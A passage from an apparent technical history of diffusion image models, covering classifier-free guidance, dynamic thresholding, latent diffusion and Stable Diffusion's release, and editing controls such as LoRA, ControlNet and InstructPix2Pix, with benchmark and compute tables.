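| Diffusion with guidance, $s = 10$ | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
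| Diffusion with guidance and upsampling | 3.94 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

In the upsampling rows, one diffusion model draws a 64×64 picture and another enlarges it to 256×256. Upsampling alone did not catch the GAN, and guidance alone did. At $s = 1$ guidance cost the diffusion model some recall, down from 0.63 to 0.52, but left it with nearly twice the GAN's. At $s = 10$ the diffusion model had almost the same precision and recall as BigGAN-deep and a worse FID, so the win depended on guiding gently. (The guided model also stayed ahead of BigGAN-deep with only 25 sampling steps.)

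BigGAN-deep could still reach higher precision than the guided diffusion model. Dhariwal and Nichol compared the two at 128×128 by varying truncation for the GAN and the guidance scale for their own model, and guidance gave the better combination of precision and recall only up to a certain precision. They also checked whether guidance made the model reproduce its training data by looking up the nearest training images for a handful of guided samples, and found no copies.

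### What the win cost

Dhariwal and Nichol measured training in V100-days, where one V100-day is one Nvidia V100 chip running for a day. BigGAN's developers had published only rough estimates for training on Google's TPU chips. Dhariwal and Nichol converted these at two TPU-days to one V100-day, so the figure for BigGAN is an uncertain range.

| Model, ImageNet 256×256 | V100-days | FID |
|---|---|---|
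| BigGAN-deep | 128–256 | 6.95 |
| Guided, 1.98 million updates | 962 | 4.59 |
| Guided, 750,000 updates | 393 | 6.49 |
| Guided and upsampled, longest training | 359 | 3.94 |
| Guided and upsampled, shorter training of the upsampler | 249 | 4.15 |
| Guided and upsampled, shorter training of both | 120 | 4.93 |

Two entries here differ from the paper's compute table, which contains errors. The table lists an FID of 3.85 for the 359-day model, but that row repeats the scores of the 512×512 model, and the paper's main results list 3.94. The table also lists a total of 126 days for the model that used the least compute, but the 110 days for its generators and 10 for its classifier add up to 120.

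The single guided model therefore took about four to eight times as much compute to train as the GAN. The two-stage version beat the GAN by two points of FID with slightly less training compute than the lowest estimate for the GAN, so diffusion did not win on ImageNet simply by using more compute in training. However, the two-stage model needed 500 passes to generate an image, compared with one for the GAN.

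### Guidance without a classifier

Classifier guidance needs an extra network trained on noisy pictures, so an off-the-shelf classifier won't work. It might also have raised its scores without making better pictures, because small changes along a classifier's gradient are a well-known way to fool classifiers, and both FID and the Inception Score rely on a classifier.

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, settled the question by removing the classifier. (A short version had appeared at a workshop in 2021.) Bayes' rule also works in the other direction, so a model that can draw pictures both with and without a label already contains a classifier:

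$$p(c|x_t) \propto \frac{p(x_t|c)}{p(x_t)}$$

Here $c$ is the label or caption. A noise prediction is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by $-\sqrt{1-a}$. If $e_c$ is the prediction with the caption and $e_u$ the prediction without it, the gradient of this implicit classifier is $-(e_c - e_u)/\sqrt{1-a}$. Putting it into the guidance formula, with $e_u$ as the starting prediction and $w$ as the scale, cancels the square roots:

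$$\hat e = e_u + w\,(e_c - e_u)$$

The method needs two small changes:

1. During training, replace the label or caption with a blank in 10% to 20% of the examples. One network then learns to predict noise both with and without it.
2. During sampling, run the network twice at each step, once with the caption and once with the blank, and combine the two predictions with the formula above.

If the network predicts noise of $e_u = 0.3$ for one pixel without the caption and $e_c = 0.5$ with it, then at $w = 7.5$, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, the guided prediction is $\hat e = 0.3 + 7.5 \times 0.2 = 1.8$. Guidance increases the caption's effect from 0.2 to 1.5, which puts the result well above both of the network's predictions.

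There are two conventions for the weight. In the formula above, $w = 1$ means no guidance. Ho and Salimans write $(1+w)\,e_c - w\,e_u$, where $w = 0$ means no guidance, so the example's 7.5 would be 6.5 in their notation: $7.5 \times 0.5 - 6.5 \times 0.3 = 1.8$. All weights below use the first convention.

On ImageNet at 128×128 with 256 steps, Ho and Salimans got an FID of 7.27 without guidance, 2.43 at a weight of 1.3 and 21.53 at a weight of 5. The Inception Score, which ignores variety within a class, rose from 82 to 158 to 421. The trade-off was the same as with classifier guidance, but sampling did not follow a classifier's gradient, so the gains did not come from fooling a classifier. The best FID also beat the 2.97 of Dhariwal and Nichol's guided model, but the comparison favors Ho and Salimans because their method used two passes per step. With 128 steps, which took about as many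 passes as Dhariwal and Nichol used, their best FID was 3.02.

Removing the separate classifier mattered more for captions than for labels, because no ready-made classifier covers every possible sentence. Dhariwal and Nichol had suggested using CLIP, OpenAI's network for matching pictures to captions, if it were trained on noisy images. Dropping some captions during training was easier and worked better. A textbook chapter in *Generative Models* (2026) suggests this is because a classifier can ignore most of a picture and still get the label right, while a model of the whole picture has to account for all of it.

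### When the weight is too high

Ho and Salimans noticed that strongly guided pictures had saturated colours. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Imagen, traced the problem to pixel values outside the permitted range.

The pixel above shows how it happens. Say that its noisy value is 0.283 at the level where $a = 0.5$. Without the caption, the network's estimate of the clean pixel is 0.1, and with the caption it is −0.1, both mid-greys. The guided noise of 1.8 gives

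$$\hat x_0 = \frac{0.283 - 0.707 \times 1.8}{0.707} \approx -1.4$$

Black is −1, so no real picture has a pixel value below that. The sampler mixes this estimate with noise and feeds it back to the network, which was not trained on such values. The error builds up with each step, so colours become extreme and the process sometimes diverges.

Clipping every estimate to the range from −1 to 1, which Saharia and colleagues call static thresholding, prevents blank images. But it turns −1.4 and −1.2 into the same black, so detail disappears and the picture still looks oversaturated. They propose dynamic thresholding instead, which sets $s$ to a high percentile of the absolute pixel values at each step, such as the 99.5th. If $s$ exceeds 1, the sampler clips the picture to the range from $-s$ to $s$ and divides everything by $s$. With $s = 1.6$, the two pixels become −0.875 and −0.75, which are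 dark but still distinct.

With this fix, Imagen could use high guidance weights and so match its captions more closely. In tests on its 64×64 model, dynamic thresholding scored clearly better on caption matching than static thresholding, at a similar or better FID. FID favours weak guidance, so for Imagen's reported FID on COCO, Saharia and colleagues used a weight of only 1.35 for the 64×64 model and 8 for enlarging its pictures.

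### Was guidance the missing piece?

In an October 2022 blog post on the year's progress, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan wrote that diffusion had been gaining momentum and that classifier-free guidance was "the key piece that unlocked the improved generations". There is a good case for this, since guidance is one of the few things that the new systems shared. Imagen works on pixels and Stable Diffusion on compressed images, and they use different kinds of text encoder for captions, but both use classifier-free guidance, as do GLIDE and DALL·E 2. Saharia and colleagues wrote that Imagen "depends critically" on it for following captions. The timing also fits, as GLIDE appeared in the same month as the workshop paper on classifier-free guidance, and DALL·E 2 four months later.

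Guidance explains only part of the improvement, however. It multiplies the difference between two predictions, so it can only strengthen what the network has already learned about the caption. If the network ignores the word "left", then $e_c$ doesn't depend on that word, and no guidance weight will put the object on the left. Better networks had also beaten GANs on LSUN without guidance. And Imagen learned from about 860 million captioned images, without which guidance would have had little to amplify.

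Irpan's claim holds up best as a claim about timing. Guidance took a few lines of code, and within months it made the images from models people could already train look much better. It probably does more to explain why the 2022 jump looked so sudden than how good the images eventually became.

### Where guidance helps and where it hurts

*Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) showed that using the same guidance weight at every sampling step, as most people had for several years, was a mistake. At high noise, when the overall composition is still open, guidance pushes samples toward a handful of "template images" per prompt. At middle noise levels it makes features crisper, and near the end of sampling it has almost no effect.

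They therefore applied guidance only in the middle of sampling. For the largest model they tried on ImageNet at 512×512, the best setting guided 6 of the 32 steps, with a weight of 2.0 instead of 1.2, and lowered the FID from 1.81 to 1.40. For the diffusion transformer DiT-XL/2, guiding 75 of 250 steps lowered it from 3.04 to 2.40. Most of the gain came from higher recall, while precision hardly changed, which means that much of the variety lost to guidance could be kept. Sampling also took slightly less computation, because unguided steps need only one pass. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) also found that varying the weight over time improves the trade-off.

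### Why it works

The usual explanation, from Dhariwal and Nichol, is that guidance concentrates samples where the classifier is most confident, but this cannot fully explain why it helps. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues built a one-dimensional example in which exact formulas replaced the network, so every prediction was perfect. Guidance did only harm there, and one of the two clusters in the data almost vanished from the samples. If guidance improves real pictures, it must be making up for something that real networks get wrong.

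Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, think that the trouble lies in the prediction without a caption, which comes from a much cruder model of the data than the prediction with one. They represent the crude model as a single bell curve and the captioned model as several bell curves at equal distances from the centre of the first. For this case they worked out the distribution of guided samples exactly, and guidance has two effects:

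- It multiplies each cluster's distance from the common centre by the weight. If the captioned model has clusters at −3 and 3 and the crude one sits at 0, a weight of 3 moves the clusters to −9 and 9. In a picture, this exaggerates whatever makes the subject distinctive.
- It then reweights the samples toward a single point, the picture that the sampler would draw if the starting noise were exactly zero. This is the loss of variety. It has a limit, since in one dimension no point gains more than a factor of $\sqrt{w}$, or about 1.7 at a weight of 3.

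Pfrommer and colleagues found both effects in large pretrained image models, with only limited collapse toward the zero-noise picture.

*Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) summarizes an earlier analysis, from 2024, in which the model without captions covers two clusters of data and the captioned model covers only one. There, high guidance weights push samples to the edge of the correct cluster, away from the other one. If the weight is large enough, a small error in the network's predictions can push samples outside the data entirely.

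A variant called autoguidance supports the idea that guidance contrasts a crude model with a better one. Its second prediction comes from a smaller or less trained version of the same model. The pictures improve even though both models are given the same label. Guidance therefore seems to work as a correction that moves the strong model's prediction further away from the weak model's mistakes.

### Doing without guidance

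If guidance corrects errors, better models should need less of it, and on ImageNet at 256×256 they do. *SWIFT* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists published FIDs with and without guidance. DiT-XL/2, from 2022, scores 9.62 without it and 2.27 with it. RAEv2, from 2026, scores 1.65 without it and 1.06 with it.

He and colleagues also moved the correction from sampling into training. They first train a small, weak model and freeze it. The main model then trains toward a target beyond the clean picture $x_0$, on the far side from the weak model's guess:

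$$y = x_0 + 0.4\,(x_0 - \hat x_{\text{weak}})$$

If the clean pixel is 0.8 and the weak model predicts 0.6, the target is 0.88. A network with limited training falls short of its target, and the deliberate overshoot offsets part of the shortfall. The weak model is no longer needed after training. Including the preparation of the weak model, an 80-epoch run (80 passes through the dataset) takes about 1.22 times as much compute as ordinary training.

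| What the model draws in | Ordinary training, unguided FID | Ordinary, guided | SWIFT, unguided | SWIFT, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels (JiT) | 22.36 | 4.08 | 12.31 | 2.86 |
| Stable Diffusion's compressed images | 10.21 | 2.43 | 6.73 | 1.90 |
| Features from the image-recognition network DINOv2 | 2.09 | 1.98 | 1.75 | 1.59 |
| Features from DINOv3 (RAEv2, a larger model) | 1.56 | 1.04 | 1.15 | 0.99 |

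The models in the top three rows have the same number of parameters and were trained for the same length of time. The model that generates in DINOv2's feature space barely benefits from guidance, while the one that generates in pixels performs poorly without it, so the need for guidance depends heavily on the space in which a model generates. SWIFT improves the results in every row, but the models in the top two rows still need guidance. For RAEv2, it reduced the best guidance weight from 1.78 to 1.20.

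Several methods described as working without guidance drop only classifier-free guidance. *Guiding a Diffusion Transformer with the Internal Dynamics of Itself* (2025) reports an FID of 1.34 without classifier-free guidance and 1.19 with it. But the 1.34 result still uses another form of guidance, in which the weak prediction comes from a middle layer of the same network. This is faster because it avoids a second pass through the network.

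All these results are for ImageNet's 1,000 labels. When models generate images from captions, guidance also has to make the picture fit the caption, and developers still use it. Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *ABRA* that their text-to-image models need less guidance the larger they are and the longer they train, but they still blank out the caption in a tenth of their training examples so that they can use guidance.

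## Compressing images to cut cost, and the controls added after Stable Diffusion

Guidance doubled the number of passes needed for each picture, so the amount of computation in each pass mattered more. A 512×512 colour picture holds 786,432 numbers, and a diffusion model that works on pixels has to process all of them at every step. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) estimated that drawing 50,000 pictures with a leading pixel model took about five days on one A100, Nvidia's top chip of 2020. Researchers reduced this computation in two ways. A cascade draws a small picture and enlarges it with further networks, while latent diffusion compresses pictures first and removes noise from the compressed form.

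### Cascades

A cascade is a chain of separately trained diffusion models. The first generates a small image. Each later model starts from noise at a larger size and takes the previous image, enlarged to that size, as an extra input at every step. Imagen's cascade goes from 64×64 to 256×256 to 1,024×1,024 pixels, and Saharia and colleagues gave the three networks 2 billion, 600 million and 400 million parameters. Most of the parameters go to the smallest image because each step takes less computation at low resolutions, and Ho, Saharia and colleagues (2021) found in *Cascaded Diffusion Models for High Fidelity Image Generation* that those resolutions matter most for quality.

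The enlarging network is trained on real photographs that a program has shrunk, but in use it receives the first model's images, which contain flaws that shrunk photographs don't have, and it turns those flaws into detailed ones. Ho, Saharia and colleagues addressed this by degrading the small images during training, adding random noise at the lower resolutions and blurring half of the examples at 128×128 and 256×256. The network then learns to rely less on the fine detail of its input.

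With the noise version, the first model can also stop early, because its unfinished output is a noisy small picture like those the enlarging network trained on. One enlarging network can train on all noise levels, so researchers can look for the best stopping point without retraining. The cascade reached an FID of 4.88 on ImageNet at 256×256 without any classifier, which was better than BigGAN-deep but worse than Dhariwal and Nichol's guided model.

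Imagen's enlarging networks also receive the amount of added noise as an input. The last one trained only on 256×256 crops of 1,024×1,024 pictures. It has no self-attention layers, which relate distant parts of a picture, so it could train on crops and still process full pictures later. Even so, a cascade has to remove noise step by step at every size, including the largest.

### Latent diffusion

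An autoencoder is a pair of networks: an encoder that compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers, and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from the grid. Latent diffusion uses one as follows:

1. Train the autoencoder on pictures without captions until the rebuilt picture closely resembles the original. Comparing pixel values alone would give blurry results, so the loss compares how an image-recognition network responds to the two pictures. It also includes a discriminator, as in a GAN, that rates small patches.
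2. Freeze the autoencoder and encode the training pictures. Train a diffusion model on the grids with the usual recipe.
3. To draw a picture, start from a grid of pure noise, remove the noise in steps, and run the decoder once.

In Stable Diffusion, the encoder compresses a 512×512×3 picture into a 64×64×4 grid, called a latent, which reduces 786,432 numbers to 16,384, a factor of 48. Imagen's first network works on 64×64×3 pictures, or 12,288 numbers, so the largest network in each system has a similar amount to process. To produce the full-size picture, Imagen then runs two more diffusion models, while Stable Diffusion runs a decoder once.

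Images can be compressed this much because most of the information in a digital picture is detail that people barely notice. The simplified loss of 2020 already gives that detail less weight, but a pixel model still has to compute over every pixel. Rombach and colleagues used the autoencoder to remove the detail once, so the diffusion model could learn what pictures contain and how they are composed.

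"High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models" tested compression by shrinking each side of the picture by factors from 1 (plain pixels) to 32. Models with factors of 1 and 2 trained slowly. At 32, quality stopped improving early because compression had removed too much information. After 2 million updates on ImageNet, the model with a factor of 8 had an FID 38 points lower than the pixel model. However, each model trained on a single A100, which could process 7 pictures per update for the pixel model and 64 for the factor-8 model, so the pixel model had trained on about a ninth as many pictures. The comparison shows what each method can achieve on one chip, and it exaggerates how much worse pixel models are when compute is plentiful.

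A fairer comparison is with the models that Dhariwal and Nichol trained on far more hardware:

| Model, ImageNet 256×256, with guidance | Training, V100-days | Pictures per second on one A100 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, single model | 962 | 0.07 | 4.59 |
| Pixels, two-stage cascade | 359 | – | 3.94 |
| Latent, sides shrunk 4 times | 271, plus 29 for the autoencoder | 0.4 | 3.60 |
| Latent, sides shrunk 8 times | 91, plus 66 for the autoencoder | 1.93 | 8.11 |

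(Rombach and colleagues list 349 days for the cascade, but its parts add up to 359. They trained on A100s and converted the time at 2.2 V100-days per A100-day. The last row used 100 steps and the other measured speeds are for 250.)

Latent diffusion took less than a third of the single pixel model's training compute, but it saved little compared with the cascade. One of Dhariwal and Nichol's shorter cascade runs took less compute than latent diffusion, at a somewhat higher FID. The larger gain was in generation, which took 2.5 seconds per image instead of about 14. The autoencoder is also reusable, so Rombach and colleagues could train models for generating images from captions, enlarging images and filling in missing parts without starting again from pixels. When people compared enlargements from the latent model and a pixel model, they preferred the latent model's 70.6% of the time.

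### What the autoencoder loses

The quality of the rebuilt pictures limits the quality of the images latent diffusion can produce. Rombach and colleagues measured that quality by passing ImageNet pictures through autoencoders of different shapes, without diffusion. The last column below converts their signal-to-noise ratios into a typical error on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Sides shrunk by | Channels | Numbers kept, out of 196,608 | FID of rebuilt pictures | Typical error per colour value |
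|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 32,768 | 0.09 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 12,288 | 0.27 | 11 |
| 8 | 4 | 4,096 | 0.90 | 16 |
| 16 | 16 | 4,096 | 0.87 | 16 |
| 32 | 64 | 4,096 | 2.04 | 20 |

The loss depends mainly on how many numbers the grid holds. Shrinking the sides by a factor of 16 with 16 channels loses about as much as shrinking them by a factor of 8 with 4 channels.

An FID of 0.90 is low compared with the generators' scores, but the errors are concentrated in fine detail. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder turns each 8×8 block of pixels, or 192 numbers, into 4. About four numbers therefore encode the shape, colour and background of a letter eight pixels tall, and about 100 encode a face 40 pixels wide. The decoder fills in plausible texture, which works well for grass but badly for small print or eyes, where people notice small mistakes.

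The autoencoder explains only part of Stable Diffusion's trouble with text and faces. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, from CompVis, the LMU Munich group that developed the method, lists a lossy autoencoder, illegible text and badly drawn faces as separate limitations. Stable Diffusion also garbled large letters, which survive compression easily. Google's Parti, which also compresses images, in its case into tokens, produced gibberish on a kangaroo's sign at 750 million parameters but spelled the words correctly at 20 billion.

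### The release of Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model that generates images from captions. Patrick Esser of the video-software company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work, and the start-up Stability AI supplied the computers. The U-Net has about 860 million parameters and the text encoder 123 million, and the whole file is about 4.2 gigabytes.

The training pictures came from LAION-5B, the German non-profit LAION's public list of 5.85 billion links to captioned web images. According to CompVis, the network first trained for 237,000 updates at 256×256 pixels on pictures with English captions, then for 194,000 at 512×512 on 170 million high-resolution pictures. It then trained for 515,000 updates on pictures that a scoring program had rated as attractive. The version released to the public trained for another 225,000, with 10% of captions blanked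 out for classifier-free guidance. Each update used 2,048 pictures. The scoring program drew on ratings from early testers of Stable Diffusion, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*.

That announcement mentions a cluster of 4,000 A100s, but the model card gives 256 chips and 150,000 chip-hours, which comes to about 24 days. Estimates of the cost vary:

- The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000* reports that figure from Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, as the market price of the chip-hours. This works out at $4 an hour.
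- Clark (2023), in *Import AI 328*, gives around $300,000, also from Mostaque. The same hours would then have cost $2 each.
- *Stretching Each Dollar*, a 2025 paper, describes a model that cost $1,890 to train and puts this at 118 times less than Stable Diffusion, which implies about $223,000.

A small company could afford any of these amounts, and the price fell quickly. According to Clark, the start-up MosaicML worked out within a few months how to train a comparable model for $160,000, and then for less than $50,000. *How We Trained Stable Diffusion for Less than $50k (Part 3)*, by Patel, Yuen and colleagues, describes the cheaper run, which reproduced the base model of Stable Diffusion 2 in 6.8 days. They worked for MosaicML, which sold training services, so they had a reason to make training look cheap. The $1,890 model used only 37 million pictures, some of them synthetic, and had an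 FID of 12.7 on COCO captions.

Stability AI released the model to researchers early in August 2022 and to everyone on August 22. The terms were unusually open for a system of this quality. Google had decided in May not to release Imagen's code or a public demo, citing the risk of misuse and the content of its training data, and OpenAI offered DALL·E 2 only through its own service. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* announced that the trained weights were free under a licence that permits commercial use but forbids certain harmful uses. The release included a filter for unwanted images that users could adjust. Generating a 512×512 image took a few seconds and 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good gaming PC had.

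Outside developers began building on Stable Diffusion within days. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, listed projects from the first six days, including a web interface that people could run at home, a demonstration of a Photoshop plugin, and instructions for running the model on a Mac. One user ran a clip from Disney's *Aladdin* through the model frame by frame to make it look three-dimensional.

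Most of the counts of how many people used Stable Diffusion come from Stability AI, which was raising money at the time:

| When | Count |
|---|---|
| Before the public release | 10,000 testers making 1.7 million pictures a day |
| First two months | 33,000 stars (bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub |
| October 2022 | 200,000 developers had downloaded the model |
| October 2022 | Over a million users of DreamStudio, the company's website, with 170 million pictures |
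| October 2022 | Ten million daily users across all channels |
| August 2026 | Over 350 million downloads of Stable Diffusion models |

The October 2022 figures come from Stability AI, with those for pictures and daily users taken from its statements to The Decoder. The GitHub count, from its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, is the easiest to check, though it measures interest more than use. The last row comes from the company's funding announcement, and one person can account for many downloads.

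### Why a finished model can take new controls

A GAN generates an image in one pass, so nobody can intervene halfway. A diffusion model produces a noisy picture at every step, along with an estimate of the finished one. A program can change either of them, and the remaining steps will blend the change into the rest of the picture, because the network moves its input toward something that looks like a real picture.

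Rombach and colleagues showed this with a method that works on any trained model. At each step, decode the current estimate $\hat z_0$ of the clean grid with the decoder $D$ and apply some operation $T$, such as shrinking. Then measure how far the result is from a target picture $y$ and adjust the predicted noise to reduce the distance:

$$\hat e = e + \sqrt{1-a}\;\nabla_{z_t}\,\tfrac{1}{2}\left\|y - T(D(\hat z_0))\right\|^2$$

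This is classifier guidance with a picture in place of a label. They used it to draw 512×512 landscapes with a model trained on 256×256 pictures. The larger landscapes were repetitive and incoherent without guidance, but using a small sample as the target kept the layout coherent. Guidance slows sampling because the gradient has to pass back through the decoder. In a separate test on enlarging pictures, it cut the output from 4.62 to 0.38 pictures per second, even with half as many steps.

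The fixed training objective also helps, because a control that needs training can use the same loss as the original model, predicting the noise with one more input.

### Image-to-image editing and inpainting

Image-to-image editing takes a picture and a caption, and needs no training. The program adds noise to the picture's latent up to an intermediate level, then removes the noise, guided by the caption. The added noise removes details but leaves the large shapes, so the result keeps the picture's layout and takes its content and style from the caption. In Willison's favourite example, a crude drawing of a few grey buildings under a dome in a yellow desert became two detailed paintings of a futuristic city with the same composition.

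The user sets a strength between 0 and 1. At 0.15, the setting for the *Aladdin* clip, the sampler runs only the last 15 of 100 steps. With Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, $a$ is about 0.83, so the mixture contains 91% of the original signal and mostly the texture changes. At 0.75, $a$ is about 0.06 and little remains beyond the broad arrangement of colours.

Inpainting replaces one region of a picture. The user supplies the picture, a mask that marks the region and usually a caption. Without extra training, the program can overwrite everything outside the mask at each step with the original picture, noised to the current level, so the network fills the hole to match its surroundings. Alternatively, a U-Net can be trained to take the mask and the remaining picture as extra input channels. Rombach and colleagues trained such a model and compared it with LaMa, a specialised inpainting system.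 People preferred the diffusion model's result to LaMa's 68.1% of the time. When choosing between a filled picture and the original photograph, they picked the diffusion model's version 21.0% of the time and LaMa's 13.6%.

### Teaching the model a new subject

A caption can describe a dog but cannot specify a particular one. Three methods add a particular subject or style to a model, and they differ in how much of it they change.

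*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced Textual Inversion, which adds one new word to a model's vocabulary and leaves the existing parameters unchanged. A text encoder starts by looking up each word in a table, which gives a list of numbers for that word. The user supplies three to five photographs of a subject, and the program trains on them with captions such as "a photo of S*", adjusting only the numbers for the new word, S*. Afterwards the user can write "an oil painting of S*". Gal and colleagues used the 2021 latent diffusion model, in which each word has 1,280 numbers, so the result fits in about five kilobytes. However, a new word can only refer to something the model can already draw, and the likeness is often loose.

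DreamBooth, which Google researchers published in August 2022, instead retrains the diffusion network itself. It also starts from three to five photographs, and pairs a rare word with an ordinary one, as in "a [V] dog". Training on so few pictures could make the network draw the photographed dog whenever a caption mentions any dog. To prevent that, DreamBooth uses the original model to generate pictures of ordinary dogs and includes them in the training. The likeness is much better, but each subject needs its own copy of the network, which for Stable Diffusion means gigabytes. Google had built DreamBooth on Imagen, which outsiders could not use, so they rebuilt it for Stable Diffusion within weeks.

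LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, falls in between. Microsoft researchers developed it in 2021 for language models. It leaves each weight matrix $W$ frozen and trains a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, it holds 1,638,400 numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ is 1,280×8 and $A$ is 8×1,280, so the correction holds 20,480 numbers, one-eightieth as many. The user supplies a set of pictures and gets a file that is usually measured in megabytes. The user can switch the correction on, scale it down, or combine it with others by adding them together. Because so few numbers can change, the model is less likely to lose what it learned before, which often happens when people continue training a large network on a small collection.

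### ControlNet

Layouts are also hard to describe in words. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) describes a method that lets the user specify the layout with a picture, such as an outline, a depth map, a sketch or a stick figure showing a person's pose. The model then generates a new image that follows both the layout and the caption.

ControlNet freezes Stable Diffusion and makes a trainable copy of the half of the U-Net that shrinks the picture, which is 12 blocks plus the one in the middle. The copy receives the layout picture $c$, and its outputs are added to the shortcuts of the frozen network. For one block $F$ with input $x$,

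$$y = F(x) + Z_2\big(F_{\text{copy}}(x + Z_1(c))\big)$$

$Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are small layers in which every parameter starts at zero. Both output zero at the start of training, so $y = F(x)$ and the combined model draws exactly as well as Stable Diffusion did. Such a layer can still learn because, if its output is $w \times u$ with $w = 0$, the correction to $w$ is proportional to $u$, which is not zero, so $w$ changes at the first update. The copy behind it begins to learn once $w$ has changed.

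This protects the copy from random signals early in training. When Zhang and colleagues gave the connecting layers ordinary random values instead, the results dropped to about the level of a much simpler design without the copy. They also found that the model draws good pictures throughout training but ignores the layout at first, then suddenly starts to follow it, usually before 10,000 updates.

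Training takes little computation because the weights in the frozen half are not updated. Zhang and colleagues trained a depth ControlNet on 200,000 images in five days on one gaming graphics card. Stability AI had used more than 12 million images and thousands of GPU-hours to train its own depth model. Twelve people studied 100 images from each model, then tried to tell which model had made each of 200 new images. Their average precision was 0.52, barely better than guessing.

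ControlNet follows its inputs only approximately. In one test, models received maps that label each region of a scene as wall, sky and so on, and a recognition network tried to recover the map from each generated picture. The overlap was 0.35 for ControlNet and 0.31 for a latent diffusion model trained for the task. On real photographs, the overlap was 0.58. FID also rose from 6.09 for Stable Diffusion without a map to 15.27 with ControlNet, though the other methods that followed maps scored worse. Users can combine several ControlNets by adding their outputs, for example to specify a pose and a depth map at once. ControlNets also work on many versions of Stable Diffusion that other people had retrained, without further training.

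### Editing by instruction

All the controls described so far require the user to prepare something, such as a mask, a set of photographs or a stick figure. In November 2022, Brooks, Holynski and Efros at UC Berkeley published InstructPix2Pix, which takes a picture and a sentence like "make it snow" and returns the edited picture.

InstructPix2Pix trained a model to edit images from written instructions. Hardly any ready-made data existed for this task, so it used other models to produce the data. It used 700 handwritten examples, each with a caption, an instruction and the caption after the edit, to train the language model GPT-3 to write many more. Stable Diffusion then drew a picture for each caption, and a technique that reuses parts of the attention between the two drawings kept each pair alike except for the edit. InstructPix2Pix then trained Stable Diffusion on the resulting 450,000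 or so examples, with the original picture as an extra input.

Guidance now has two things to amplify, the picture $c_I$ and the instruction $c_T$, and each gets its own weight:

$$\hat e = e(\varnothing,\varnothing) + w_I\,\big[e(c_I,\varnothing) - e(\varnothing,\varnothing)\big] + w_T\,\big[e(c_I,c_T) - e(c_I,\varnothing)\big]$$

Raising $w_I$ keeps the result closer to the original image, and raising $w_T$ makes the edit stronger. The method handled changes of style, season or material well. It did poorly on instructions to count or move objects, which Stable Diffusion itself could not do reliably.

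### Compression and editing by 2026

Most image models with a published design still compress images. Google moved from Imagen's pixel cascade to latent diffusion with Imagen 3 in 2024. Developers have mainly made the compression milder. Stable Diffusion 3 and the first FLUX models keep the 64×64 grid for a 512×512 picture but use 16 channels instead of 4, which reduces the data 12-fold instead of 48-fold. This preserves small text and faces much better, and the larger networks of 2024 and later can handle the extra data. OpenAI and Google publish little about the designs of their current systems, including how much they compress images.

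In research, one-step models that work directly on pixels have become competitive again, but He and colleagues found that models working on compressed images still score better at equal size and training length. Their best scores came from using features of image-recognition networks instead of the 2021 autoencoder. These features describe what a picture contains, and a separately trained decoder turns them back into pixels.

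Editing has changed more. In 2025, OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 Kontext. In all three, the user attaches one or more pictures and describes the change. Kontext does this without an add-on. It encodes both the attached picture and the one it is drawing into grids and joins them in one sequence, so the transformer's attention can copy a face or a jacket from one to the other. The same network also generates images from captions alone. A single photograph is often enough to put a person in a new scene, which used to require a DreamBooth training run.

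Instructions have replaced masks and retraining for most everyday edits, but some add-ons are still useful. LoRA remains a common way to give an open model a consistent style, since dozens of pictures convey a style better than a sentence does. Layout pictures also remain useful, because a stick figure fixes the position of an elbow more precisely than words can. Some newer models take them directly, such as the September 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit, which accepts depth maps, outlines and poses as input pictures without ControlNet.

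## From class labels to sentences: text encoders and captions

ImageNet has only 1,000 classes, so a diffusion model trained on it can store one vector (a list of numbers) for each class and use that vector to adjust its activations at every denoising step. No table can hold a vector for every sentence, so a text-to-image system needs a text encoder, a network that turns a caption into vectors. The three best-known systems from December 2021 to May 2022 used different encoders. OpenAI trained one from scratch for GLIDE and built DALL·E 2 around CLIP, its network for matching pictures to captions. Google used a language model trained only on text for Imagen.

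### How a caption reaches the picture

A tokenizer first splits the caption into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text encoder, usually a transformer, then turns each token into a vector. Attention mixes information between the tokens, so the vector for "bank" differs between "river bank" and "bank robbery".

The image network can use these vectors in two ways. It can take a single vector that summarizes the whole caption and treat it like a class label. Or it can use all of them through cross-attention, in which every region of the picture draws on the words that matter to it. Rombach and colleagues write the operation as

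$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$Q$ holds one vector per region of the picture, computed from the U-Net's activations. $K$ and $V$ each hold one vector per token, computed from the text encoder's output. Multiplying $Q$ by $K$ gives a relevance score for every pair of region and token. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors, keeps the scores from growing with $d$. The softmax then turns each region's scores into shares that add up to 1.

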